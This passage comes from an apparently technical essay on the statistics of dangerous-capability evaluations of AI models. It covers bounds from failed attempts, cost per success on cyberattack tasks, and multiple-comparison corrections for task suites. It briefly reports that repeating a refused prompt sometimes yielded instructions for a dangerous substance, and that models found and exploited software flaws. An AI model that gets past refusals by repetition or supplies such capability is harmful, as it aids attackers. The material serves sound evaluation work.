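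[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n,

which is close to e^(−np/2) when p is small. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result halves the odds only if p is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. At exactly that rate, a model with elevated risk would pass all 100,000 trials 25% of the time, while a model with half the rate would pass 50% of the time. At lower rates the two models are even harder to tell apart.

This boundary depends on the required change in the odds and on the rates being compared. Requiring the odds to change by a factor of 100 instead of two raises it to about 9 in 100,000. Keeping the factor at two but comparing the elevated rate with a rate near zero, instead of with half the elevated rate, lowers it to about 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm lies below the boundary. Even for a harm that does, 100,000 clean trials give an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000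 on the harm rate.

Kaur calculates how much the odds must change from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, needs the odds to change by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

All of these numbers depend on a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. Test prompts often come in families written from the same template, and responses within a family are often similar. In one of Kaur's examples, a correlation of 0.1 within families of 25 prompts reduces the effective number of trials to about 29% of the number run. A scoring rule that also counts borderline outputs gives a higher rate, which is easier to test for. Similarly, an evaluator could count how often the model completes a bottleneck task rather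 than the whole route.

Better elicitation may help more than extra attempts. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would find harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign found no harmful output, the odds of elevated risk would fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 prompts with no harmful output at a harm rate of 0.1%. The percentages are illustrative, and checking the 90% would require a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial, since the tester chooses each one based on earlier responses. For actors who learn from failure, evaluators can likewise run whole campaigns and count each as one attempt.

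Whether very rare successes matter depends on how many tries an actor can make. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 gives an actor with 100 tries a 0.1% chance of success, which may be tolerable. If an evaluator makes 100,000 attempts and all fail, the result can support an inability claim for an actor with up to 335 tries when r, the tolerable chance of success, is 1%, or about 23,000 tries when r is 50%. The developer can't use its own service's usage limits to justify a smaller number of tries, m, because an inability claim has to hold with the safeguards removed. Money, time and the risk of detection can still limit how many tries the actor makes.

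### What a success costs the actor

In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one example, a model succeeded in 1.7% of its runs at a challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme. Each run cost $3.81, so each success cost $224 on average. The model succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, at a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, but each run cost $40.18 and each success $965. The task with the lower success rate was therefore cheaper to complete, and more achievable for an actor who can retry freely.

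Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved if the cost is manageable. Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in how developers test their models. Its *Publications* page lists work on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That interest doesn't affect the arithmetic behind the measure, but it might affect the decision about which costs are manageable.

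An average cost also doesn't show how much success depends on luck. An actor who budgets $224 for the first challenge has about a 63% chance of success, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance. For the second challenge, a 95% chance would require about $2,900. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using an Anthropic model to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run that would be. The whole search took 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

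Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely limit of the model's ability. That seems too generous, because after n failures at cost c each, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The expected cost per success could therefore be as low as nc/3, a third of what the evaluator spent. Irregular recommends reporting the amount spent, and contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The 95% lower bound on the average cost of a success is about $3,300 for the first task and 67 cents for the second. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a related measure, the lowest spending that reaches a fixed score. This measure has no finite value if the model cannot reach that score, so it also needs a lower bound when every attempt fails.

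Prices also change over time. Irregular warns that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting the amount of text the model processes alongside the price. Costs can also change between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success, while its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar or slightly higher cost for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Costs also differ between actors, because some have better tools than the evaluator and others pay more because they cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for these differences.

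### When a failure ends the campaign

Money is the main limit on repeated attempts only when failures have few other consequences. Carlini and colleagues ran their searches on isolated copies of the software, so a failed run alerted nobody, and for many kinds of flaw a program could automatically confirm a success. Under these conditions, even a very low success rate can be dangerous. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but an attacker with a private copy of the browser could afford that many attempts.

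A failed attempt against a live target can do the attacker far more harm. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group attacking one particular system, where a failure may alert the defenders, close that route permanently or cause a political crisis. Expected cost per success is not very informative for this kind of attack, where a high chance of success within very few tries matters more.

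Most threats probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each failure has probability d of ending the campaign, for instance because the defenders notice it and repair the flaw, and the actor otherwise keeps trying. Each try then ends the campaign with a success with probability p, or with a failure with probability (1 − p)d. The chance that the actor eventually succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

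If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the actor's chance of succeeding before a failure ends the campaign is 1% if every failure ends it, 9% if one failure in ten does, and 50% if one in a hundred does. If failures never end the campaign, an actor with any positive success rate eventually succeeds unless money or time runs out first.

A person who can easily query a model many times may still get only a few tries at a dangerous task. Jones and colleagues found that repeating a prompt the model usually refuses can sometimes, with enough repetitions, yield useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. But a person without expertise may be unable to tell the correct instructions from the wrong ones without trying them in a laboratory. The relevant number of tries is then the number of laboratory trials the person can carry out, which may be only two or three.

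The threshold can therefore differ greatly between tasks in the same suite, as in these hypothetical examples:

| Task | Tries available | Tolerated chance r | Threshold p0 | Failures needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over an ordinary online account | 20 | 50% | 3.4% | 87 |
| Breaking into a closely watched power company | 1 | 1% | 1% | 299 |
| Finding a serious flaw in downloadable software | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 28,434 |

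A success rate of 0.5% would be acceptable for the power company, while 0.1% would be about ten times too high for the downloadable software. When thresholds differ this much, the task with the highest success rate may not be the one that disproves the inability claim. The developer should therefore divide each task's success rate by that task's threshold and bound the largest ratio, which must be below one.

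## When a claim about many tasks needs a multiple-comparison correction

To bound the largest ratio of success rate to threshold, a developer has to combine results from many tasks, and chance can make any of them look safer than it is. With 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 92%. (Figures without a named source are again simple arithmetic.) The usual remedy is a multiple-comparison correction, a stricter standard for each test that keeps the chance of any error small. Whether an inability claim needs one depends on what the developer wants to say about the tasks:

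1. **The whole-suite claim:** no task in the suite reaches its threshold.
2. **Task-by-task claims:** each of these particular tasks has a success rate below the bound stated for it.
3. **The within-reach claim:** at least one task is above its threshold.

The whole-suite claim needs no correction, however many tasks the suite contains. The other two usually do.

### Certifying a whole suite

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) studies the same problem for manufactured goods. An upholstery fabric is acceptable only if it is strong enough, keeps its colour and resists fire. The buyer wants only a small risk of accepting a fabric that fails any of these requirements. Berger's rule is to test each property at level alpha, as if it were the only one, and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. The risk of accepting a bad fabric is then at most alpha.

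For a task suite, the rule says that a task passes if its ordinary 95% upper bound is no higher than its threshold, and that the developer certifies the suite only if all K tasks pass. The proof is short:

1. Suppose certifying the suite would be a mistake. Then at least one task is within reach. Call it task j.
2. The developer certifies the suite only if every task passes, including task j.
3. Task j passes with probability at most alpha, because that is how the test for a single task works.
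4. The probability of false certification is therefore at most alpha.

The other tasks can only make false certification less likely, since each is one more test the model has to fail. The proof also doesn't assume that the tasks are independent, which Berger considers a practical advantage. For example, the industry standard for upholstery sets nine requirements, and it would be very hard to model how all nine measurements vary together but fairly easy to test each one. Statisticians call the method an intersection-union test.

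The same argument works for bounds. Let U_i be the ordinary 95% upper bound for task i, and let task j now be the task with the highest true success rate. The largest of the bounds is at least as large as U_j, so

P(max U_i ≥ p_max) ≥ P(U_j ≥ p_j) ≥ 1 − alpha.

The largest uncorrected bound is therefore a valid 95% bound on the highest success rate, even if the developer doesn't know which task has that rate. In the hypothetical suite with ten attempts per task, the developer can say with 95% confidence that no task has a success rate above 60.7%, the bound for the task the model solved three times. If the tasks have different thresholds, the developer divides each bound by its task's threshold, and the largest result is a valid bound on the largest true ratio of success rate to threshold.

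*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives another case in which two tests need no correction. To show that two treatments differ by less than some margin, a researcher has to rule out both that the first is better by at least that margin and that it is worse by at least that margin. At most one of these possibilities can be true, so the researcher can run each test at the full level alpha.

### A bound on the sum of the success rates

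If the model never succeeds at anything, and attempts at different tasks are independent, the results support something stronger than a bound on the highest rate. The probability that all n attempts at all K tasks fail is the product of the terms (1 − p_i)^n. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p),

P(every attempt fails) ≤ e^(−n(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K)).

If the sum of the rates were greater than ln(1/alpha)/n, this probability would be below alpha. The sum therefore has a 95% upper bound of ln(1/alpha)/n, or about 3/n, whatever the number of tasks. For 50 tasks with 20 failures each, the bound on the sum is 15.0%, hardly more than the 13.9% bound on any single task. (It is the earlier bound of 0.3% on the average, multiplied by 50.)

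The sum is the expected number of successes for an attacker who tries each task once, so a bound on it is useful when small chances add up.

If the developer only needs the chance of at least one success, it doesn't have to assume that the tasks are independent. It can group the attempts into n rounds, each with one attempt at every task. If s is the chance that a round contains at least one success, and the rounds are independent, then all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^n, the same formula as for a single task. After 20 rounds without a success, s is at most 13.9% at 95% confidence. Drug trials can combine outcomes in a similar way. According to the US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), a trial can count a heart attack, a stroke or a death as one combined outcome. The trial then tests only that outcome, so it needs no multiple-comparison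 correction.

Independence between tasks matters much more for the expected number of successes. Suppose that in each round the model solves either all 50 tasks or none, depending on a single chance event. Twenty failed rounds are still compatible with a 13.9% chance of solving all 50 in a round, which would make the expected number of successes per round about seven (50 × 13.9%) rather than 0.15. This problem arises when the same chance event affects several attempts, for instance when the model tackles several tasks in one session and an early mistake spoils them all. Tasks that merely require the same skill do not cause it, because attempts at them can still be independent even if their success rates are similar.

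*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a related warning about certificates that bound an AI agent's chance of completing a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. These certificates depend on assumptions that the audits don't test, including how far results carry over to other conditions. Changing these assumptions can substantially change the certified budget. A developer who reports a bound on the sum should therefore say why the attempts were independent. The bound on the highest rate requires only that attempts at the same task be independent.

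### Saying which tasks are out of reach

Suppose a task counts as within reach if the model's true success rate is at least 1%, and the rate is exactly 1% on all 50 tasks. Evaluators make 299 attempts at each task, and a task passes if every attempt fails, which happens about 5% of the time (0.99^299 = 0.0495). If the tasks are independent, two or three pass on average, and a developer who declares each passing task out of reach has a 92% chance of being wrong about at least one. But the chance that all 50 pass is less than one in 10^65, so a developer who certifies the suite only when every task passes has practically no chance of certifying it falsely.

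The next table varies how many of the 50 tasks have a success rate of 1%, with the rest at zero.

| Tasks at 1% | Chance that all 50 tasks pass | Chance that at least one task at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22% |
| 50 | practically zero | 92% |

A developer whose model solved three tasks may still want to claim that the other 47 are out of reach. This is a set of task-by-task claims, because the developer picked the 47 tasks after seeing the model fail at them. Suppose four tasks have a true success rate of 1% and the other 46 have a rate of zero. The model has a 17% chance of solving exactly three of the four at least once, in which case the developer would falsely claim that the remaining 47 tasks are out of reach. If the developer had excluded the same three tasks before testing, the statement would have been a whole-suite claim about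 47 tasks, with at most a 5% chance of error.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides alpha by the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and alpha at 5%, each statement may have at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any error among the 50 statements is at most 5%. As Hemerik notes, this holds however the tests depend on each other. After 299 failures, the corrected upper bound on a task's success rate is

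1 − 0.001^(1/299) = 2.3%,

compared with 1.0% without the correction. The developer can therefore say that the 47 unsolved tasks all have success rates of at most 2.3%.

Bounds corrected in this way are simultaneous bounds, meaning they all hold together with the stated confidence. In the suite with ten attempts per task, the correction raises the bound on the unsolved tasks from 25.9% to 49.9%, and the bound on the task with three successes from 60.7% to about 80%. Without the correction, the stated confidence applies to each bound separately. If every task's true rate were just above 25.9%, the chance that all 50 uncorrected bounds held together would be 7.7% (0.95^50).

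Šidák's correction replaces alpha/K with 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/K). For 50 tasks, this allows each statement a 0.1025% chance of error instead of 0.1%. The derivation assumes the tests are independent, and Hemerik warns that the method can fail when they are negatively correlated. After 299 failures, both corrections give a bound of 2.28%, so the gain hardly seems worth the extra assumption.

Holm's correction is more useful if the threshold is fixed in advance. A task's p-value here is the probability of seeing no more successes than the evaluator saw if the task's success rate were exactly at the threshold. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with alpha/K, the second with alpha/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. All tasks before that point count as out of reach. Holm's method rules out every task that Bonferroni's does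 and sometimes more, and it also allows any kind of dependence between the tasks' results.

Suppose the threshold is 2.3% and the model attempted each of 50 tasks 299 times, solving three of them once each and the rest never. The 47 unsolved tasks have p-values of 0.00095, so they pass under either method. The three solved tasks have p-values of 0.0077, which is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.001. Under Holm's method, their limit is 0.05/3, or 0.017, because only three tasks are left, so all three pass. Holm's method gives a list of tasks that pass, not a bound for each one, so a developer who wants separate bounds would normally use Bonferroni's.

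In this example, however, the developer would do better to make the whole-suite claim. The uncorrected 95% upper bound for a task with one success in 299 attempts is 1.6%. This is the largest of the 50 bounds, so the developer can say that no task in the suite has a success rate above 1.6%. If the developer set the three awkward tasks aside, the corrected claim about the other 47 would be weaker.

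If the model had solved the three tasks a third of the time, the largest uncorrected bound would be about 38%, and the corrected statement about the other 47 would be far more informative. The developer should decide which kind of claim to make before looking at the results. If it reports whichever claim looks better afterward, the chance of error can be as high as 10%. Dividing the 5% between the two claims would keep that chance to at most 5%.

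### Correcting only for the unsolved tasks

It may seem wasteful to correct for 50 tasks when the developer's statement covers only 47. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, examine this question for things like genetic mutations in tumour samples and species at survey sites. They want to bound the largest probability among the categories that have not yet appeared. A task that the model has never solved is such a category, and each attempt is a sample in which it could have appeared. If the number of categories K is known, Bonferroni's correction gives an upper bound of approximately

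ln(K/alpha)/n.

Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the unseen categories makes the bound too low too often. The data determine which categories are unseen, and a category with a fairly high probability can be missed by luck.

Correcting only for the unsolved tasks can cause a large error. Suppose all 50 tasks have a true success rate of 1.23%, and evaluators again make 299 attempts at each. If the tasks are independent, there is a 59% chance that exactly one or two remain unsolved. A developer who corrected only for those would state a bound of 1.00% for one task or 1.226% for two, both below the true rate. The method would therefore be wrong 59% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. With 47 unsolved tasks, this shortcut is less harmful but also has little benefit, because it only lowers the bound from 2.28% to 2.26%.

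Colombi and colleagues find a legitimate way to use the data. They replace K with an effective number of categories, in which a category counts for less the more often it has appeared. Suppose the model solved 25 of the 50 tasks on about half of its attempts and never solved the rest. If we ignore a small remainder term in their formula, the bound on the unsolved tasks would fall from about 2.3% to 2.2%. The reduction is small partly because the formula includes an allowance for error in estimating the effective number. It would be even smaller in a typical inability argument, where the model seldom solves anything and so nearly every task counts in full.

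They also show that no method can do much better in general. In their worst case, k tasks have the same success rate q, and the model always solves the others. Any bound below q is wrong whenever at least one of the k tasks remains unsolved. With independent tasks, this has probability

1 − (1 − (1 − q)^n)^k.

To keep this at or below alpha for every q above the bound, the bound must be at least

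1 − (1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/k))^(1/n),

which is Šidák's bound for k tasks. For small alpha and large n it is close to ln(k/alpha)/n. With 47 tasks and 299 attempts it is 2.3%, the same as Bonferroni's bound to one decimal place. Any method that always keeps its promised confidence must therefore sometimes give a bound of about this size.

In simulations with up to 10,000 categories, all the methods Colombi and colleagues compared reached their nominal 95% coverage. Most came close to 100%, so the bounds were usually higher than the simulated probabilities required. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, the refined methods assume that categories appear independently. Both approaches need a known number of tasks, so an unlimited set of possible tasks requires a different method.

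### What a combined test of all the tasks shows

Some statistical methods combine the evidence from all the tasks into one test. They can be very sensitive, but a developer can easily misread the result. These methods test the global null hypothesis that every individual hypothesis is true, which here means that every task is within reach. Rejecting it therefore shows only that at least one task is out of reach, meaning below the threshold.

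Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the total by −2. If all K tasks were exactly at the threshold and the p-values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the result would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the model failed in all 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. Each p-value is 0.9^20, or 0.12, so no task is significant on its own at the 5% level. Fisher's statistic is 211, well above the 124 needed for significance at that level. The developer could truthfully report very strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model can do all 50 tasks at least 10% of the time. But the highest success rate could still be 13.9%, so the result doesn't rule out that the model can do one dangerous task more than 10% of the time.

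Simes's method sorts the p-values and rejects the global null hypothesis if the smallest is at most alpha/K, or the second smallest is at most 2 × alpha/K, and so on. If the model fails 66 times at one of the 50 tasks, that task's p-value is 0.00095 for a threshold of 10%, and Simes's method rejects the global null hypothesis even if the model solves the other 49 tasks on every attempt.

These methods are better suited to showing that some task is above the threshold. The evaluator reverses the individual null hypotheses, so that each is that the task's success rate is at or below the threshold. Rejecting the global null hypothesis then means that at least one task is above it. For example, suppose the threshold is 5% and the model solved each of the 50 tasks in two of ten attempts. A task with a success rate of exactly 5% would be solved at least twice 8.6% of the time, so no single task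 provides significant evidence. Fisher's method combines the 50 results into a statistic of 245 and easily rejects the global null hypothesis. It doesn't identify which task is above 5%, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether there is cause for concern may not need that information. Hemerik cautions that Fisher's method tends to reject too often when the p-values are positively correlated, whereas Simes's is usually reliable in practice.

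Evaluators who search many tasks for an alarming result need a correction because they have many chances to find one by luck. In the suite with ten attempts per task, the model solved one task three times. At a true success rate of 5%, three or more successes in ten would occur only 1.2% of the time, which would be good evidence of a higher rate if this were the only task tested. But if all 50 tasks had a success rate of 5%, there would be a 44% chance of at least one such result. After Bonferroni's correction, the evidence is strong enough to show that the task's success rate is above 1%, but not that it is above 5%.

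The results are inconclusive. They don't show that the model is safe at a threshold of 5%, because the upper bound on the task's success rate is still 60.7%. The evaluators can make new attempts at that task and analyse only those. They need no correction, because they chose the task before seeing the new results.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using the Bonferroni and Simes corrections when evaluating several capabilities at once. They treat a capability as absent if its true success rate is below a threshold p0, and derive exact tests for this based on the number of successes in n independent trials. They also derive a sequential version that lets evaluators check the evidence as they go and stop once there is enough. The sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Applying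 their methods to published data, they find that several widely cited evaluations had too little data to show that a capability was absent at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Whether a developer needs a multiple-comparison correction depends on how they use the results. A developer who wants to list the capabilities a model lacks needs Bonferroni's correction or a similar one, since every item on the list could be wrong. If the developer claims only that the model lacks all of them, each test can use the full alpha. Bonferroni's correction would be safe for that claim but needlessly strict, and could make an adequate evaluation look inadequate. Simes's test of the global null hypothesis would show only that the model lacks at least one of the capabilities, so it couldn't support either claim without further steps.

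### Whether requiring every task to pass is too strict

Drug regulators face a similar choice between requiring success on every measure and accepting success on any one. In the FDA guidance's migraine example, trials can require a drug to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. The FDA calls these co-primary endpoints and does not ask for a correction, because the trial can succeed in only one way. A burn treatment, by contrast, might count as effective if it either speeds healing or reduces scarring. A useless treatment then has two chances to look effective, so the trial needs a correction. With ten independent endpoints, each tested with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug would appear to work on at least one about 22% of the time.

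An inability claim about a whole suite is like the migraine trial, with each task as an endpoint. It shares the drawback that good candidates fail more often. In the FDA's example, a drug with an 80% chance of succeeding on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. Likewise, a model whose success rates are all acceptably low has more chances to fail certification as the suite grows.

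Some people have suggested relaxing the standard for each endpoint to make up for this, for example by testing at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA calls this unacceptable because it could undermine the evidence for each effect the drug must have. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, object that the FDA's rule can be much stricter than it appears. If a drug has no effect on either of two endpoints, and the tests are independent, it passes both with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%, far below the 2.5% the regulator accepts. Testing each endpoint at 15.8% would raise the chance of mistaken approval to 2.5% and give effective drugs a much better chance of passing.

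The calculation is correct, but it covers only drugs that have no effect on either endpoint. Under the relaxed rule, regulators would approve a drug 15.8% of the time if it did nothing for nausea but relieved headaches so well that it was certain to pass the headache test. That is more than six times as often as intended. Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge that the right adjustment depends on how the two tests are correlated, but this problem arises even when the tests are independent.

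Berger shows that the risk of accepting a bad product is greatest in this mixed case, when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. The risk then reaches alpha. If several properties are bad, the product is more likely to fail at least one test. The table of tasks at 1% shows the same pattern, with the whole suite passing 5.0% of the time when there is one such task and 0.25% when there are two. The strictness is unavoidable because a developer that doesn't know which case it is in needs a rule that allows for the worst one.

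Relaxing the rule would be much more harmful with 50 tasks than with two endpoints. To give a model with a 1% success rate on every task a 5% chance of passing, the developer could test each task at a significance level of about 94%. That would require only six failed attempts per task, or 300 in total. A model with a 1% success rate on one task and zero on the others would pass 94% of the time. Even with a 30% success rate on that one task, it would pass 12% of the time (0.7^6). Like rejecting the global null hypothesis, passing under the relaxed rule is evidence only against the model being able to do every task in the suite.

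A less strict rule might be defensible if developers could show that dangerous abilities always appear together, so that no model is good at one task and bad at the other 49. Gemini 2.0 Flash's uneven results on easy and hard challenges make this hard to believe.

Berger also shows that, under further conditions, no other reasonable rule accepts good products more often while keeping the risk of accepting bad ones at alpha. A rule is reasonable here if better measurements never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The conditions assume continuous measurements, so the result doesn't apply exactly to counts of successes. It still suggests that a developer who wants fewer safe models to fail should collect more data instead of looking for a more lenient way to combine the tests.

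### When the developer has several chances to pass

Requiring every task to pass controls the error from having many tasks, but not the error from having many chances to pass. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate on one task, and the developer repeats the whole evaluation until all 50 tasks pass. If each evaluation has a 5% chance of falsely certifying the model, a developer willing to run up to ten independent evaluations has a 40% chance of getting a false certification. A reviewer who sees only the last evaluation can't tell that there were earlier ones. If the developer instead pools all the attempts, the model's earlier successes still count as evidence that it has the capability.

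Discarding tasks has a similar effect. If a developer removes the three tasks the model solved from a suite of 50 and certifies the remaining 47, it makes task-by-task claims look like a claim about the whole suite. The FDA asks companies to specify all endpoints and analyses before the trial and not to change the analysis plan once they know which patients received the drug. Evaluators could likewise fix the tasks, thresholds, scoring rules and numbers of attempts in advance, with an exception for faulty tasks.

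Testing several setups can mislead, depending on how the developer uses the results. Suppose evaluators try each of 50 tasks with four setups of prompts and tools. If they certify the model only when all 200 task-setup pairs pass, Berger's proof applies unchanged and they need no correction. If they report only the setup with the fewest successes, the model has had four chances to pass, and this would also defeat the purpose of elicitation.

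However, corrections need a limit. Niehaus and colleagues point out that the FDA is practically certain to make at least one error across all its decisions, but if it corrected for all of them, it would almost never approve a new treatment. They argue that the correction should depend on how the tests relate to the decision. In one of their examples, a trial measures a drug's effect on women and on men. Approving the drug for women doesn't require an effect on both groups, and an effect on men alone wouldn't justify it.

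If a developer's decision to release a model depends on the model being incapable of both cyberattacks and biological weapons development, the tests must show that it is incapable of every relevant task, and each test can use the full alpha. If the developer decides separately whether to relax the safeguards against each harm, it makes two claims, and either can be wrong. It may reasonably accept a 5% risk of error for each decision, but it cannot claim 95% confidence that both are right unless it corrects for making two claims.

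## How many attempts are needed as the number of tasks grows

A developer who claims only that no task in a suite is within reach needs no multiple-comparison correction, but still has to test every task, and that usually costs more than a correction would. Take a suite of K = 50 tasks, a threshold p0 of 1% and a permitted error alpha of 5%. (Figures without a named source are again simple arithmetic.) For the whole-suite claim, the model has to fail 299 times at each task, or 14,950 times in all. If the developer instead wants a simultaneous bound of 1% for each task, Bonferroni's correction allows each bound an error of only alpha/K. The number of failures per task then has to satisfy

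(1 − p0)^n ≤ alpha/K, and so n ≥ ln(K/alpha) / −ln(1 − p0).

For 50 tasks this gives 688 failures per task and 34,400 in all.

| Tasks | Failures per task, whole-suite claim | Total | Failures per task, simultaneous bounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 299 | 2,990 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 50 | 299 | 14,950 | 688 | 34,400 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 299,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

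The correction grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of tasks, so each tenfold increase in K adds about 229 required failures per task. Going from one task to 1,000 multiplies the total number of attempts by 1,000 even without the correction, which multiplies it by a further 3.3. At $1.84 a run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the 50-task suite would cost about $27,500 for the whole-suite claim and $63,300 for simultaneous bounds.

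The number of attempts needed grows at least linearly with the number of tasks under any design. Suppose evaluators certify the suite after n_j attempts at each task j, all of them failures. A model with a 1% success rate on task j and zero on the others would produce the same record with probability 0.99^(n_j). This probability must be at most 5%, so n_j must be at least 299. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves a similar lower bound for rules that choose each attempt based on earlier results, and the same proof covers a suite of separate tasks. Under any rule, certifying a model that never succeeds takes at least about 14,900 attempts on average.

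### Spreading a fixed budget over more tasks

Suppose the developer can run only 1,000 attempts and divides them equally among K tasks, and every attempt fails. Each task then has 1,000/K failures, and the upper bound on the highest success rate is 1 − alpha^(K/1000).

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Bound on the highest success rate | Bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
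| 50 | 20 | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% | 0.3% |

If attempts at different tasks are independent, the bound on the average stays the same because it depends only on the total number of failures. A developer who reports the average can therefore make a suite look more thorough by adding tasks, even though each task gets fewer attempts. Trying 1,000 tasks once each provides almost no information about the highest success rate, since a single failure lowers the upper bound on a task's success rate only from 100% to 95%. Trying ten tasks 100 times each gives a much better bound, but only for those ten.

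When some tasks get more attempts than others, the least-tested task determines the bound. If the model fails 1,000 times at each of 49 tasks and ten times at the last one, the bound on the highest success rate is 25.9%, despite 49,010 failures. Software engineers face the same problem when they test a system's components separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo for components that never failed in testing. If the system fails whenever any component does, the bound on its failure probability is ln(1/alpha) divided by the number of tests of the least-tested component.

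An equal split is therefore best when all tasks have the same threshold. When thresholds differ, each task's number of attempts should be roughly inversely proportional to its threshold. Among the three tasks in the earlier table of thresholds, the downloadable software task would get almost 99% of the attempts.

### How often an acceptable model fails

A stricter test also raises the chance of a false alarm, which means failing to certify a model whose success rates are all acceptably low. Suppose the true success rate on every task is one in 10,000, a hundredth of the threshold. The model passes a single task with 299 failures 97% of the time. But to pass all 50 tasks it must fail 14,950 times without one success, which happens with probability

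0.9999^14,950 = 22%.

The developer would fail to certify this acceptable model almost four times in five.

The remedy is to allow a few successes and make more attempts. If the rule allows c successes per task, n has to be large enough that a task exactly at the threshold would produce c or fewer successes with probability at most alpha:

Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) p0^k (1 − p0)^(n − k) ≤ alpha.

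For c = 1 and a threshold of 1%, the left side is 0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1). It first falls below 5% at n = 473, which means 23,650 attempts across the 50 tasks. Each task still has its own test at level alpha, so Berger's proof applies and the risk of false certification remains at most 5%. If the true success rate on every task is one in 10,000, each task has a 99.89% chance of at most one success in 473 attempts, and the chance that all 50 tasks pass is 0.9989^50, or about 95%.

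| Successes allowed per task | Attempts per task | Total for 50 tasks | Pass rate if every task is at 1 in 10,000 | Pass rate if every task is at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14,950 | 22% | practically zero |
| 1 | 473 | 23,650 | 95% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 628 | 31,400 | 99.8% | 27% |
| 3 | 773 | 38,650 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 52,450 | over 99.9% | 96% |

When the true success rate p is small, the chance of more than c successes in n attempts at a task is about (np)^(c + 1)/(c + 1)!, and the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a suite of K tasks is at most K times the exact probability for one task. To pass 95% of the time with no successes allowed, a model's success rate on every task must be below about one in 290,000, which is 2,900 times lower than the threshold. Allowing one success per task reduces this factor to about 100, and allowing five reduces it to about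 ten. The closer an acceptable model is to the threshold, the more attempts it takes to distinguish it from an unacceptable one.

Larger suites require only slightly more leniency. With 1,000 tasks and a true success rate of one in 10,000 on each, the model would be certified 34% of the time if one success per task were allowed, and 96% of the time if two were allowed.

A task can be called out of reach even if the model has completed it once, because the claim is only that the success rate is below 1% under the setup used. One success in 473 attempts is compatible with that. But an attacker might be able to raise the rate by repeating what worked. For example, if the model succeeded because it happened to try a particular tool, the attacker could tell it to use that tool every time. Evaluators should therefore read the record of every success they allow, and if they find a change that might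 make success more likely, test the task again with that change.

### Stopping early

If an evaluator plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and then continues to 473 to apply the more lenient rule, the chance of error can exceed 5%. Each rule alone has an error of at most 5%, but using both gives the model two chances to pass. A task with a success rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time, or 9.3% of the time if the evaluator were also willing to continue to 628 attempts with two successes. With no limit on extensions, the task would almost certainly pass eventually. A rule that may certify after some successes therefore needs its own calibration, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes.

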